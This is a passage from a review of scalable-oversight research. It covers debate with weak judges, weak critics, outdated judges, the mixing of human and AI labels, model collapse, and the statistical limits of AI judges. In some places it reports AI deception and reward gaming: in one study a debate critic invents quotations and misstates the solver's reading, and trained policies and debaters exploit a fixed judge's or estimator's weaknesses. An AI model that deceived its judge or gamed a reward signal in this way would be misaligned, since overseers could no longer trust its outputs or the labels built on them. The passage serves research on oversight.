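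Some deception by the critic is tolerable, because only the solver's first answer matters after training. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. Debate still worked better than the judge alone. Letting the solver reply to the critique raised accuracy further, almost to the level of debate with the normal judge.

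### When a critic improves a weak judge's labels

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied the judge's labels without training a policy on them. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. In debate, another copy of that model also said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages its performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge cannot score well by accepting every answer.

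The table shows how adding the critic changed this score, in percentage points. The last column gives two figures, without and with the critic, for the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the answer itself.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in score | Judge checked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
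| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The critic helped in three pairings, and the small changes in the other two could be due to chance. A simpler judge prompt reduced the first gain to 7.3 points.

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critique as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critique instead of testing it. The strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that alone was not enough for debate to help. Because the two conditions present in the successful pairings always occurred together,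 five pairings cannot show which one matters more. The successful pairings also used the most capable models.

Most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong answers. The judges in the three successful pairings accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of them, while rejecting about as many right answers as before. This is valuable for training. If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, one round of filtering triples the odds that an answer is right. If it accepts only 21% of wrong ones, filtering multiplies those odds by about 4.3.

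Elasky and colleagues caution that they tested labels, not trained policies, and that better labels "do not guarantee" a better or more robust policy. Unlike DeepMind's critic, the critics in their study had no chance to learn what persuades a particular judge. Further argument may also affect labelling and training differently, since rebuttals changed almost nothing in their study but a rebuttal helped in DeepMind's training runs with the weakened judge.

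In June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) added mathematics problems and described the condition more simply, as a minimum level of judge capability. Debate would then be least useful for the weakest judges, which need the most help. DeepMind's weakened judge did benefit, but it was a capable model with its reasoning switched off, so it may still have been above the minimum.

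### A weak critic that gives advice instead of verdicts

In both debate studies, a weak model makes the final decision. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the weak model as a critic and leaves the answer to the strong model. For example, a model that cannot work out the number of days between two dates may still suggest checking for a leap year, and the strong model can follow that suggestion using its own knowledge of the calendar.

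They first tried this without any training. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, answered a question, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from the same family criticised the answer, and Phi-4 revised it. The table gives the percentage of questions for which at least one of 16 attempts was right. GPQA consists of difficult science questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. For the "best" and "worst" columns, the researchers reused one critique across all 16 attempts. Where possible, they chose one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one for "best", and one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one for "worst".

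| Test | No critique or revision | Worst critique | A new critique each time | Best critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 83.8 | 83.3 | 90.4 | 92.4 |
| IFEval | 77.8 | 88.0 | 90.8 | 90.9 |

On GPQA, a bad critique eliminated the benefit. On IFEval, even the worst critiques were followed by a gain of 10 points, so much of the improvement probably came from the chance to revise. Jin and colleagues did not test revision without a critique, which would have separated the two effects. They also found a small gain on competition mathematics, where critiques from a model with a first-attempt accuracy of 40% raised the strong model's accuracy from 72% on its first attempt to 75%.

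To make the improvement last, they train the strong model to behave as if it had seen the critique. Let $x$ be the question, $y$ the model's original answer and $f$ the critique. For each token $y_t$, training reduces

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\ \|\ \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big),$$

where the second distribution comes from a frozen copy of the same model with the critique in view. The student's target is therefore its own advised behaviour, and it never imitates the weak model's answers. After each round the student writes new answers, and the critic comments on those.

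A critique enters the training data only if it is relevant and useful according to a rubric and the strong model's revised answer is correct. The revised answers are used only for this filter. On IFEval, average accuracy over eight attempts rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 held-out GPQA questions, a smaller Qwen model improved from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell back to 39.3% by the end of training.

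The filter weakens the claim that a weak model supervised a stronger one, because something other than the weak critic must decide whether each revision is correct. Training on the same checks without a critic might have produced part of the gain, but the researchers did not make that comparison. An advantage over using a weak judge is that the student gets no reward for the critic's approval, so it has no incentive to exploit the critic's errors.

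### Judges become outdated

A fixed judge can become less reliable even if no policy is being optimised to exploit it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges with 8 to 24 billion parameters on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. The judges had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to the same mathematics problem, both written by the same model. The weaker models solved 17–26% of the problems and the stronger ones 42–50%.

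The researchers trained three models as judges, using three training methods for each. All nine judges were less accurate on the stronger models' answers than on the weaker models', by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on those answers than judges trained on the weaker models' answers. They were about as accurate on the weaker models' answers, with differences between −3.3 and +2.1 points. Continuing to train an existing judge on the stronger models' answers also removed much of the loss in accuracy.

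In almost every case, judges also did worse on questions that were not in their training data, by as much as 10 points.

A policy changes in a similar way during training, as its answers become steadily less like those the judge learned from. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that a judge would lose some accuracy from this alone, before the policy found any of the judge's weaknesses. Their remedy also requires known correct answers, which they used to train each judge, so a developer who wants to keep a judge up to date on other tasks needs a continuing supply of trusted labels.

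### Does help raise the ceiling or delay exploitation?

Debate raised DeepMind's peak accuracy by 2 points, so it did more than delay the decline. It is less clear how long the policy would have stayed near that peak with normal training, because Kenton and colleagues trained with debate at a quarter of the usual learning rate and used only about half of each batch to train the solver. Slower training would postpone exploitation by itself. It does not as easily explain why a rebuttal helped with the weakened judge, but the judge's MCC still declined in those runs.

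Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. A critic that learns alongside the solver might prevent this, because it can respond to new tricks as they appear, but it can also learn tricks of its own. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models on prover–estimator games, a related form of debate, and found that the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information.

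Another option is to replace the judge during training. Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate what this could achieve. If a developer trains a new reward model at each of $k$ equal stages, the final true reward rises by

$$\beta\,d\,\log k.$$

With invented values of $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.15$ and $d=10$, one reward model gives a true reward of about 1.5, and four in succession give about 3.6. This would raise the ceiling, but the calculation assumes that each new reward model scores the policy's current answers as accurately as the first scored the original ones. That requires a labeller that can still judge the current answers correctly. If the same weak model labels every stage, each new reward model will learn the labeller's systematic errors, and the policy can keep exploiting them.

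## Mixing human labels with AI labels

Human labels are the usual remedy for a labelling model's systematic errors. People may have information the model lacks, and they make different mistakes, so their labels can reveal errors that the model would repeat however many labels it produced.

### Noise and bias

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic data has little noise but more bias. Human data is harder to collect and filter, but it gives a very reliable signal once developers have cleaned it. Synthetic data is easier to start with, but its systematic errors can have unintended effects on the model trained on it.

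Suppose people and a model both rate the quality of an answer. Human ratings are right on average but vary with a standard deviation of 1, while the model's rating is always 0.3 too high. The average of $n$ independent human ratings has an expected squared error of $1/n$. The model's ratings have a squared error of $0.3^2=0.09$ however many are averaged, because averaging reduces noise but not bias. It therefore takes at least twelve human ratings, with an expected squared error of 0.083, to do better than the model.

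The developer can do better still by combining the two. If the AI rating gets weight $w$ and the human average gets the rest, the expected squared error is

$$0.09\,w^2+\frac{(1-w)^2}{n},$$

and with the best choice of $w$ this falls to $1/(n+11.1)$. An unlimited supply of AI ratings is therefore worth about 11 human ones. With twelve human ratings, the best weights are roughly equal, and the error drops to 0.043, about half of what either source achieves alone.

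Careless mixing loses this benefit. If the developer averages twelve human ratings with 1,200 AI ratings and gives each rating equal weight, the human ratings barely affect the average, and the error is 0.088, larger than with the twelve human ratings alone. To choose good weights, the developer needs a rough idea of the model's bias, which they can learn only from trusted labels.

Human data can be very noisy. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses votes from Chatbot Arena, whose operators had flagged 10,000 examples of activity by bots and hostile users. In the paper, a language model relabelled the ordinary votes and agreed with the human label 68% of the time. This rate doesn't show which was wrong when they disagreed. If a single voter has a 75% chance of picking the answer most people prefer, a judge that always picked that answer would agree with only 75%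 of votes. A judge that picked it 86% of the time, with errors independent of the voters', would agree with 68%.

Filtering can remove some of this noise. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users answers from two models, one known to be stronger than the other. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's answers more often, while careless users may choose at random. Suppose attentive users pick the stronger model 80% of the time. A user choosing at random is then about 87 times as likely as an attentive user to pick it in exactly 10 of 20 comparisons. However, the method can't recognise an attentive user with unusual tastes, so it might remove real preferences as noise.

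### Choosing which prompts people label

The benefit of human labels also depends on which questions people label. Suppose again that 30% of date questions span a leap day, and that the labelling model always leaves the day out but makes no other mistakes. People get 80% of the leap-day questions right and make varied mistakes on the rest. If people label a random 30% of the dataset, only 24% of the leap-day labels are right, and at least 70% repeat the model's answer. A student that gives the most common answer still gets every leap-day question wrong. If people instead label the same number of questions, but exactly those that span a leap day, 80% of the leap-day labels are right and the student can learn to answer all of these questions correctly.

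Developers rarely know in advance where a model's errors are concentrated. Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, describes how researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) tried to learn which prompts to send to people:

1. They built MultiPref, a set of more than 10,000 preference pairs that both crowdworkers and GPT-4 had labelled.
2. They made mixed versions of the data, with human labels on some pairs and GPT-4's on the rest. They trained a reward model on each version and scored it on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers.
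3. They fitted a performance prediction model, which estimates this score from the number of human-labelled pairs with particular features, such as a long prompt or two similar answers.
4. They used the predictor to compare many other mixtures without training on them, and chose the one with the highest predicted score.

The predictor is a quadratic regression, so it can represent a benefit that grows and then shrinks. As an invented example, if people label $n$ thousand prompts of a certain kind, the gain might be $0.8n-0.1n^2$ points. The gain would peak at 1.6 points with 4,000 human labels and fall to zero with 8,000. The best plan would then be to have people label some prompts of that kind and GPT-4 label the rest.

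On RewardBench, a version of MultiPref with about 37% human labels and the rest from AI beat the all-human version. Three other preference datasets showed similar patterns. Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or had a moderate number of goals and constraints. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a human label, while the most complex may be at least as hard for people as for the model.

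The mixture could beat all-human data only if GPT-4's labels were more useful than human labels on many of the remaining pairs. The study therefore supports using human labels selectively rather than for every pair.

It also evaluated only reward models, and did not show that a policy trained against the best one would write or judge answers better than GPT-4, the labeller. Because the predictor had learned to predict RewardBench scores, the method may have favoured mixtures that suit that benchmark in particular. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that reward models' scores on newer benchmarks do not consistently improve as their RewardBench scores rise from about 80 to over 90.

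*RLTHF* (2025) has people correct AI labels instead of dividing the prompts between people and AI in advance. A language model labels everything, and developers train a reward model on the result. They use the reward model's scores on that data to help choose which labels people should check, then repeat the process. The aim is to match the quality of fully human labels with much less human work.

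Some developers have divided the labelling by subject. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), people judged helpfulness and a model judged harmlessness in the first work on RLAIF. Lambert interprets later research as favouring a split by difficulty, in which people label a set of challenging examples and models label most of the data.

### How much human data is enough

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, measured the effect of replacing human examples with synthetic ones. They used eight datasets, each for either checking claims against a text or answering questions about a text. GPT-3.5 Turbo read the texts, along with a few human examples, and wrote new claims or questions with their labels. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on training sets of equal size with different shares of synthetic examples.

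On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples did little harm to performance, but replacing the last 10% caused it to drop steeply. In training sets of 5,000 examples, including just 125 human examples (2.5%) reliably gave better results than including none.

Ashok and May also estimated how many synthetic examples would match the benefit of 200 additional human ones. They assumed that performance $y$ grows with the logarithm of the number of synthetic examples $x$:

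$$y=a_0+a_1\log x.$$

If 200 human examples raise the score by $\Delta$, a purely synthetic set has to grow by a factor of $e^{\Delta/a_1}$ to match it. With $a_1=1$ and $\Delta=2$, for example, a set of 3,000 examples would have to grow to about 22,000. The table gives the median estimates for four datasets.

| Dataset | Synthetic examples needed to match 200 human ones | Synthetic examples per human one |
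|---|---|---|
| FEVER (claims) | 237 | 1 |
| ROPES (questions) | 6,006 | 30 |
| WANLI (claims) | 16,905 | 85 |
| FairyTaleQA (questions) | 36,901 | 185 |

The exponential makes these estimates fragile. For FairyTaleQA, the middle half of the estimates runs from about 15,000 to 813,000, and Ashok and May advise against taking the figures literally. The figures still help show when human data is worth its price. If a human example costs 130 times as much as a synthetic one, as in Banerjee's helpfulness data, human examples would be the better buy only for FairyTaleQA. That price ratio comes from preference pairs and could be quite different for claims and questions.

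A few human examples may help mainly by showing the student how people write questions, since people wrote every test set. GPT-3.5's questions were longer than people's, and its examples copied more wording from the texts. To check for this kind of effect, the researchers trained students on some fact-checking datasets and tested them on another. More synthetic data still lowered accuracy, so the benefit of human data was not specific to one dataset's style, though it could still depend on how people write in general. The study compares students only with one another, so it does not show whether human examples helped any of them outperform GPT-3.5.

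The 90% figure is not a general threshold. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) trained language models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with 30%, 60% or 90% of the real text replaced by synthetic text throughout training. All of these models predicted real text less well than one trained only on real text, and the gap was largest at high synthetic shares. With 90% synthetic text, larger models fell further behind than smaller ones when training was short or of medium length. Poor synthetic text did harm even when the model then trained on the usual amount of real text. Predicting real text is a stricter test than answering questions, because any difference between synthetic and human text counts as an error.

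Banerjee and colleagues found that synthetic preference labels reach high win rates at a small fraction of the cost of human labels, but adding more soon stops helping, while human labels can eventually reach higher win rates. They recommend starting with synthetic labels and paying for human ones only where the further improvement justifies the expense. They trained student models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters, so the pattern may differ for larger models. They mixed the two kinds of data in proportion to the money spent on each, and leave open whether a few well-chosen human labels would raise the limit of synthetic data more cheaply.

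### People guiding AI labellers

Liu, Zeng and colleagues used well-chosen human labels to guide AI labelling at a much larger scale. Their pipeline starts with a set of "gold" pairs that people label under a strict protocol, and "silver" pairs that language models label. It then repeats four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the silver pairs and test it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair, find similar unlabelled pairs, taking more where the reward model did badly. If it gives the human choice a probability $p$ of 0.5 or less, take eight. Otherwise take $8(1-p)$, rounded up, which is only one when $p=0.9$.
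3. Have several language models label these new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples.
4. Add the new human and AI labels to the gold and silver sets.

Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. The reward model and the language models then filtered a far larger pool without further human work, helped by a second reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. In all, the researchers kept 26 million of 40 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8, and GPT-4o, used as a judge, averaged 70.4.

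The researchers tested the parts of the first round separately. When language models filtered new preference pairs on their own, the reward model's average rose by only 0.1 points, which could be chance. When people did the filtering, it rose by 2.3 points. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points to what they achieved alone, so the human labels also improved the AI labels on other pairs. In an earlier version of the pipeline, 12 million additional unfiltered pairs left the reward model no better than it had been at the start, so quantity did not make up for the lack of filtering.

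A second experiment suggests that much of the benefit came from how people worked. Annotators who saw only the conversation and two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. When they also had AI-written notes on the task and on what a good answer needed, the gain was 1.1 points. It was 3.2 points when they followed the full protocol, which required them to use a search engine for factual claims and to have a language model run and check code. The annotators worked on different pairs in each condition, and reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points beforehand, so the first two gains are hard to tell apart, but the third is clearly larger.

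These human labels were partly AI labels, since annotators could consult leading language models as long as they made the final decision themselves. The experiment supports combining people with AI tools but does not show how much information came from the people.

### Model collapse

Human data also has a role when models train on earlier models' output over many generations, which can cause model collapse. According to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), the models first lose rare cases, known as the tails of the distribution. Later their output becomes much less varied and bears little resemblance to the original data.

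Chance alone can cause the first stage. If something appears in a share $q$ of texts, the probability that it is missing from a sample of $M$ texts is $(1-q)^M$. Suppose one medical report in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and each generation learns from 1,000 reports that the previous one generated. The disease has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation. Once it is gone, a model that learns only from its predecessor's reports cannot recover it.

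The researchers tested this by fine-tuning a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuning each new generation on text from the one before. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. It started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points when they kept none of the original data. When they kept a random 10% of it in every generation, performance fell only slightly. Those models also trained for twice as many passes, so the retained data may not explain the whole difference.

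Medical records show why the rare cases matter. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained four successive generations of models on synthetic clinical notes. The number of different medical terms fell from 656 in the real notes to 222. In synthetic radiology reports, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample by the fourth generation. Generating more synthetic data did not prevent the decline, but mixing in real data and filtering for quality preserved diversity.

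Whether developers keep the old data makes a large difference. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the training data in each generation with adding the new data to everything before it. For linear regression, they could calculate the result exactly. If the first model has a test error of $E_1$, the error after $n$ generations is

$$E_n=nE_1\ \text{ with replacement},\qquad E_n=E_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}<\frac{\pi^2}{6}E_1\ \text{ with accumulation}.$$

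Under replacement, each generation adds the same amount of new random error. Under accumulation, the $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data, so it adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's error. The table gives errors as multiples of $E_1$. Its third column covers the case where the developer discards the old data but generates a larger synthetic set each time, to match the size of the accumulated one.

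| Generation | Old data replaced | Replaced by a growing synthetic set | Everything kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

A larger synthetic set slows the decline, but only keeping the earlier data, including the original, stops the error from growing without limit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained small language models on simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories, so even AI-written original data could prevent collapse, as long as it stayed in the training set for later generations of models.

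Many of the most alarming predictions assume that developers delete the old data after each generation. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider this unrealistic, though they still regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat. They also found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, which helps explain why researchers sometimes disagree over whether a result counts as collapse. Some developers also collect new human data, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives how much weight this data needs in each generation to prevent collapse.

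### Avoiding decline and exceeding the labeller

Keeping the original human data limits how much later models degrade, but does not make them better than the first. In the regression model, the sum $\sum 1/i^2$ is never below 1, so no generation has a lower expected error than the first. The synthetic data contains no new information about the truth. Preventing collapse by mixing in old human data therefore does not show that the student can exceed its labeller.

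Improving on the labelling model requires another source of information, such as new labels or a check on the synthetic data. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports that models trained only on unfiltered synthetic data did worse than the model that generated it, even with more data. But when an imperfect verifier selected the better examples, models trained on those examples could outperform the generator.

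Repeated checking also has a limit. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a process in which a model generates data, a person or another model accepts or rejects each example, and the first model retrains on the accepted examples. In one test, an image model was initially trained on only 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of retraining with a verifier, its images looked comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000 digits, while retraining without a verifier led to severe degradation.

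They also prove, for linear regression, that the student eventually settles on the verifier's estimate of the truth. If that estimate has an error of 0.3, a student that starts with an error of 1 improves a great deal, but one that starts with an error of 0.1 eventually gets worse. A stricter verifier changes how fast the student settles, but not where. In the first rounds, filtering can help by removing random error, but the verifier's bias remains and eventually dominates. A biased human verifier would set the same kind of limit as a biased model.

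### When people are the weaker labellers

Lambert's rule assumes that human labels have little bias, which becomes less plausible as models overtake the people judging them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* notes that people find it hard to evaluate the complex behaviour of models that surpass them. Annotators already face this problem on a smaller scale. *Users as Annotators* points out that as language models are used more, annotators see prompts on subjects they may not know.

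Suppose people share a misconception that makes all their ratings 0.4 too high, in addition to the random variation. The average of $n$ human ratings then has an expected squared error of $0.16+1/n$, so no number of ratings can match a model that is off by 0.3, which has a squared error of 0.09. Mixing would still help if the two biases were in opposite directions, but if they were in the same direction, the best mixture would give human ratings no weight.

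One option is to use experts, who may not share the misconception. But experts are scarce and expensive. Only about 5.5% of the preference data from Arena counts as "expert", according to *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. Lambert notes that the cost of human labour stays roughly constant while models keep improving, so experts will tend to be worth the money on fewer questions.

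Tools let people judge answers they could not judge unaided, as in the Skywork experiment, and debate has a similar aim. But an annotator who relies on a language model may repeat its errors. If the labelling model and the annotator's assistant both leave out leap years when calculating dates, consulting the assistant makes the human label less independent, while running a calendar program would expose the mistake. The Skywork protocol allowed annotators to use both language models and other tools, and the experiment did not separate their effects.

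The strongest reply concerns questions that people have the authority to decide. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can play. They can extend the designers' judgement to new cases, in which case the designers may overrule them. They can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they can have authority, as representatives of the wider population, to decide how a system should behave. Someone who labels "45 days" as correct is giving evidence, and a more accurate model could do that job better. When a representative group decides how much weight a chatbot should give to avoiding offence, its decision sets the answer rather than estimating it, so a more capable model could not overrule the group by being more accurate.

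These roles call for different ways of collecting labels. To settle a fact, developers should choose knowledgeable annotators and can average out disagreement as noise. To measure community standards, they should keep the disagreement, because they want to know how opinion splits, for example that 60% of people find an answer offensive. If annotators have authority, checking their labels against the designers' preferred ones would defeat the purpose of giving them that authority. Filtering out users whose choices look random could also exclude people with minority preferences.

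Coyne thinks human annotators have authority only under certain conditions. They should be a random or representative sample, and the developers must agree to be bound by their decisions. Crowdworkers and visitors to a voting site do not automatically meet these conditions, so the argument from values supports collecting human data that does meet them more than it supports current practice. Coyne recommends breaking annotation into separate questions and choosing a suitable model of the annotator's role for each. On this view, a developer might let an AI labeller check dates and code while a representative panel decides how the assistant should handle contested values. An AI judge could still predict the panel's decisions on new cases, but its labels would only be evidence of what the panel would decide, so the developer would have to check them against the panel itself.

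## How many human labels a weaker judge can replace

Developers need human labels to evaluate a new model as well as to train it. On hard questions, only experts can tell whether an answer is right, so a developer may have an existing model judge most of the answers and ask people about only a few. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) work out how many human labels this can save when the new model is at least as accurate as its judge.

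In this setup, an answer's true score is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The judge also gives every answer a 1 or a 0, at almost no cost, and people supply true scores for a small random sample. The developer wants to know the model's accuracy, which is its average true score. The same mathematics applies to the share of comparisons a model wins or the share of its replies that are safe.

### How a judge can reverse a ranking

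Suppose a judge answers 84% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a developer uses its answers to grade three other models. Each model gets every question right that the judge gets right, plus some that the judge gets wrong.

| Model | True accuracy | Score against the judge's answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 98% |
| B | 90% | 94% |
| C | 94% | 90% |

When one of these models correctly answers a question that the judge gets wrong, the judge marks it wrong, so the best model ranks last. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal happens on yes-or-no questions for any set of models strictly better than the judge in this sense.

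One real model is rarely better than another on every question, so their rankings tend to be scrambled rather than reversed. When the researchers marked the ten best models on a public leaderboard against the answers of Llama 3 70B, which scores 79% on the knowledge test MMLU, the order changed a great deal. GPT-4, which scores 84%, also badly distorted a ranking of Claude Sonnet and fictitious models that the researchers had made by correcting some of Claude's mistakes.

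A judge with 84% accuracy gets 16% of its verdicts wrong, and those errors can favour some models over others. A model that is right 50% of the time can score 66% if every error on its answers is in its favour, while a model that is right 80% of the time can score 64% if every error goes against it. In the worst case, a judge would have to be more than 99% accurate to reliably rank two models that are two points apart. Errors that affect all models equally do much less harm. In another test on MMLU, a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random preserved the ranking almost perfectly.

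High agreement with people is weak evidence that a judge's scores are safe to use. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated experiments in which the things being compared were equally good and counted how often a standard test on the judge's scores found a difference. For ratings on a scale, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement with people was between 0.8 and 0.9, which researchers often call almost perfect. For yes-or-no scores, higher agreement lowered the risk. But even with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.81, a biased judge could produce a false finding about 37% of the time, when the test was meant to allow 5%.

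### Measuring the judge's error and removing it

A developer can correct the judge's average with a small set of human labels. The usual method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), has three steps:

1. Average the judge's scores over a large set of answers.
2. Have people score a small random sample of answers, and work out how far their average lies above or below the judge's average on the same sample.
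3. Add this difference to the judge's overall average.

Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 100,000 answers. People then check 500 other answers from the same model, of which the judge accepts 82% and they accept 75%. The judge is 7 points too generous on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 73%. With $N$ judge scores $\tilde s$ and $n$ answers that also have a true score $s$, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j).$$

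This estimate is correct on average even if the judge is biased, because the judge's mean error appears in both terms with opposite signs and cancels out. But the sample must be random, and the developer has to repeat the measurement for each new model, since a judge may overrate one model and underrate another.

An old calibration can fail badly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had judges compare the worked solutions of newer models with those of older models of known ability, and used the verdicts to predict how well the newer models would do on harder questions. The predictions were usually accurate for programming and cybersecurity. But judges from late 2024 greatly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. The mean squared error was 6.20 for these models and 0.24 for the other models of that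 period. Hiding the reasoning text from the judges removed only about half of the error.

The correction also has a sampling error of its own. If the judge is nearly always right, the difference $s-\tilde s$ is nearly always zero, and a few labels measure its average precisely. A poor judge can add more noise than it removes. Developers can therefore give the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_j+\lambda\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\tilde s_j\right).$$

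At $\lambda=0$ this is the average of the human labels alone, and at $\lambda=1$ it is the correction described above. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the true ones. If $r$ is the correlation between them, then $r^2$ is the share of the variance in the true scores that the judge's scores can predict. Unlimited judge scores remove the uncertainty that comes from this share, but only human labels can reduce the rest. With the best $\lambda$, the human labels are therefore worth

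$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

labels without a judge. A correlation of 0.6 turns 1,000 labels into about 1,560. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with yes-or-no scores from random samples, if it knows nothing else about the questions or the judge.

The gain is smaller when the number of judge scores is limited. Arawjo gives the formula $n/(1-r^2(1-n/N))$, where $N$ now counts all the answers, including those that people label. With 10,000 answers, the 1,000 human labels are equivalent to about 1,480. In his simulations, judges with an $r^2$ of 0.4 multiplied the effective number of human labels by about 1.6 on average, while those with an $r^2$ of 0.2 sometimes gave almost no benefit. He recommends at least 30 human labels for each system in a comparison.

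Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human labels a study needs to reach a given precision. When $r^2$ is 0.7, a study that would need 200 human labels without a judge needs 65 with 2,000 judge scores. More judge scores could not reduce this below 60, which is $200\times(1-0.7)$. In her examples, assigning more of the human labels to the kinds of questions on which the judge is less reliable saved up to a further 13%.

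### Why a weaker judge can at most double the labels

Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly. A judge that accepted every answer would be right 95 times, but its verdicts would be useless. Compared with that judge, another judge gains one correct verdict for each wrong answer it rejects and loses one for each right answer it rejects. If it is right 95 times or fewer, at least half of its rejections must therefore be mistaken.

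The most useful judge of this kind would reject all five wrong answers and five of the right ones. It would be right 95 times, as often as the model, and its $r^2$ would be 0.47, which multiplies the value of the human labels by 1.9. In this best case, where every answer the judge accepts is right and half of its rejections are mistaken, the multiplier is 2 minus the share of answers it rejects, so it approaches but never reaches 2 as rejections become rarer. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that if a judge's verdicts are right at least half of the time but no more often than the model's answers, then $r^2$ is at most 0.5, and the judge can at most double the value of the human labels.

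Many judges fall far short of this. The judge in the ranking example is wrong whenever model B is wrong, and on a yes-or-no question two wrong models give the same answer, so it accepts all of model B's wrong answers and rejects only right ones. Its $r^2$ is about 0.007, so adding its labels would make 1,000 human labels worth about 1,007. A judge that is strictly worse than the model in this way can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1.125.

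The researchers then calculated the highest possible multiplier for real judges. On MMLU, they used the answers of leading 2024 models to mark other models. The multiplier stayed below 2, often well below, except when these judges marked Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 and human experts compared chat replies from six models, the multiplier sometimes came close to 2 but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it stayed below 2 even when the strongest model studied marked the weakest.

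A judge can convey more information by giving probabilities instead of a plain yes or no. When Llama 3.1 405B did this on MMLU, the multiplier rose for every model but stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, the stronger model. Treating MMLU's 57 subjects separately, in case a judge that was weaker overall was stronger in some of them, didn't help much either. With GPT-4 judging two stronger models, the multiplier was below 2 in every subject.

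The theorem compares the judge's verdicts with the model's answers, so the limit is looser when checking an answer is easier than producing it. In an extension of the theorem, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can multiply the labels by up to 4. The limit also applies to people. If crowdworkers are less accurate than the model they mark, their labels can save at most half of the expert labels.

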